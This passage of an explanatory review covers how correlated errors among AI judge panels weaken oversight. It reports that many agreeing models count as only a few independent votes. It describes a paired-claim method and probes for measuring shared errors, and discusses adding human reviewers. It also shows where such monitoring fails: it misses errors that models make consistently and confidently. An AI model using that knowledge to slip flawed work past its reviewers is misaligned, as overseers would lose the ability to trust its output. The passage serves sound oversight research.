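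Other panels give similar figures. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges, and changing the model family or the prompt style didn't remove the shared errors. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study on product data, 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges, but together they outperformed each individual judge. A panel can therefore still be useful, as long as nobody treats 21 matching votes as 21 separate pieces of evidence. The same caution applies to research papers that share an assumption.

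Kohli estimates that panels of people were worth about twice as many independent votes, 4.0 to 5.8. But the answer key was the majority view of 100 people, so the test can't detect errors that most people share, the kind that matters most here. If most people shared a bias, their biased answer would count as correct, and a model that avoided the bias would be marked wrong.

### Finding shared errors without an answer key

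Real oversight usually has no answer key, so Gorbett and colleagues looked for a way to measure shared errors without one. They used 15 open models that judged whether claims were true.

The method uses pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so the method can detect the error without knowing which claim is false. If two models both accept both claims, they share an error. Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them, but both also accept the true claim in only 6 of those 10. The method then shows that the shared error rate is at least 6%, when the actual rate is 10%.

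In at least some of the other four pairs, both models may have accepted "larger" and rejected "smaller". Those answers are consistent with each other, so checking for contradictions can't reveal that 61 is not larger than 72. Gorbett and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no method can certify more shared error from unlabelled answers than this one does. The method therefore works worst on models that are consistently wrong. On three of the datasets, typically 8% to 37% of what two models both accepted was false, but the method could certify only 2% to 11%.

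The researchers also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell true claims from false ones using each model's internal activity instead of its written answers. The table shows how often two reviewers both accept a false claim, split into the overlap expected by chance and the extra overlap from correlated errors. The figures are averages for one type of probe, with the written answers adjusted so that both methods accepted the same number of claims.

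| Share of false claims | Written answers | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept by chance | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Extra overlap from correlation | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| Both accept, total | 13.3% | 9.1% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the first row. Each probe made fewer mistakes, so two probes were wrong together less often, but their errors were at least as correlated as those of the written answers (0.28 against 0.25). The comparison also favours the probes, because only they were trained on labelled examples.

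Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, joint acceptance rose slightly. An overseer would usually do better to choose an accurate second model than one from another developer. However, these models judged fixed claims, and errors may overlap more when one model reviews another's writing.

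### Whether the shared errors are human ones

Shared training text could explain why models make the same errors. If most models were trained on text containing the same popular misconception, they may all repeat it. But models may also share errors because some questions are hard for all of them, because developers train them in similar ways, or because they were trained on each other's output. None of these studies separates the causes.

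Kohli found that difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed about an item, explained at most about a third of the panels' shortfall. Gorbett and colleagues' results are weak evidence against misconceptions as the main cause. Errors in the models' written answers were slightly less correlated on TruthfulQA (0.24), whose questions tempt people into false beliefs, than on a set of plain facts (0.28).

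The biases of individual judges are easier to link to human biases, since anchoring and majority-following are well known in people. But the resemblance doesn't show that models inherited these biases, and these experiments didn't compare models trained on different text.

### Adding people to the panel

A human reviewer adds a more independent view than a second model would if her errors overlap less with the first model's. For example, if her errors correlated at 0.4 with a model's, and two models' errors correlated at 0.6, then by Kohli's formula she and one model would count as about 1.4 independent votes, and two models as 1.25. That gain is modest, and Kohli leaves open whether panels of people and models would do much better than panels of models alone. Shi and colleagues saw considerable room for people and models to complement each other, but the methods they tested for combining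 judgements did little better on average than the better source alone.

How much the person helps depends on how the panel uses her. If she has one vote alongside nine models, she can't change the result when the models all agree. If she only settles disagreements, she never sees the errors they share. She could instead check a random sample of the cases on which they agree. In Kohli's main test, she would find about nine errors in 100 such checks, and the overseer could also use that rate to judge how far to trust agreement elsewhere.

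A human reviewer can find more errors than she would in a random sample by checking the claims that the models accepted with the least confidence. When Gorbett and colleagues ranked jointly accepted claims by how close the probes had come to rejecting them, about 23% of the tenth closest to rejection were false, compared with 10% overall. But this method still misses the errors that models make confidently.

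A human reviewer's vote doesn't help where she shares the models' bias, so an overseer should still remove any earlier score before a person or model reviews the work.
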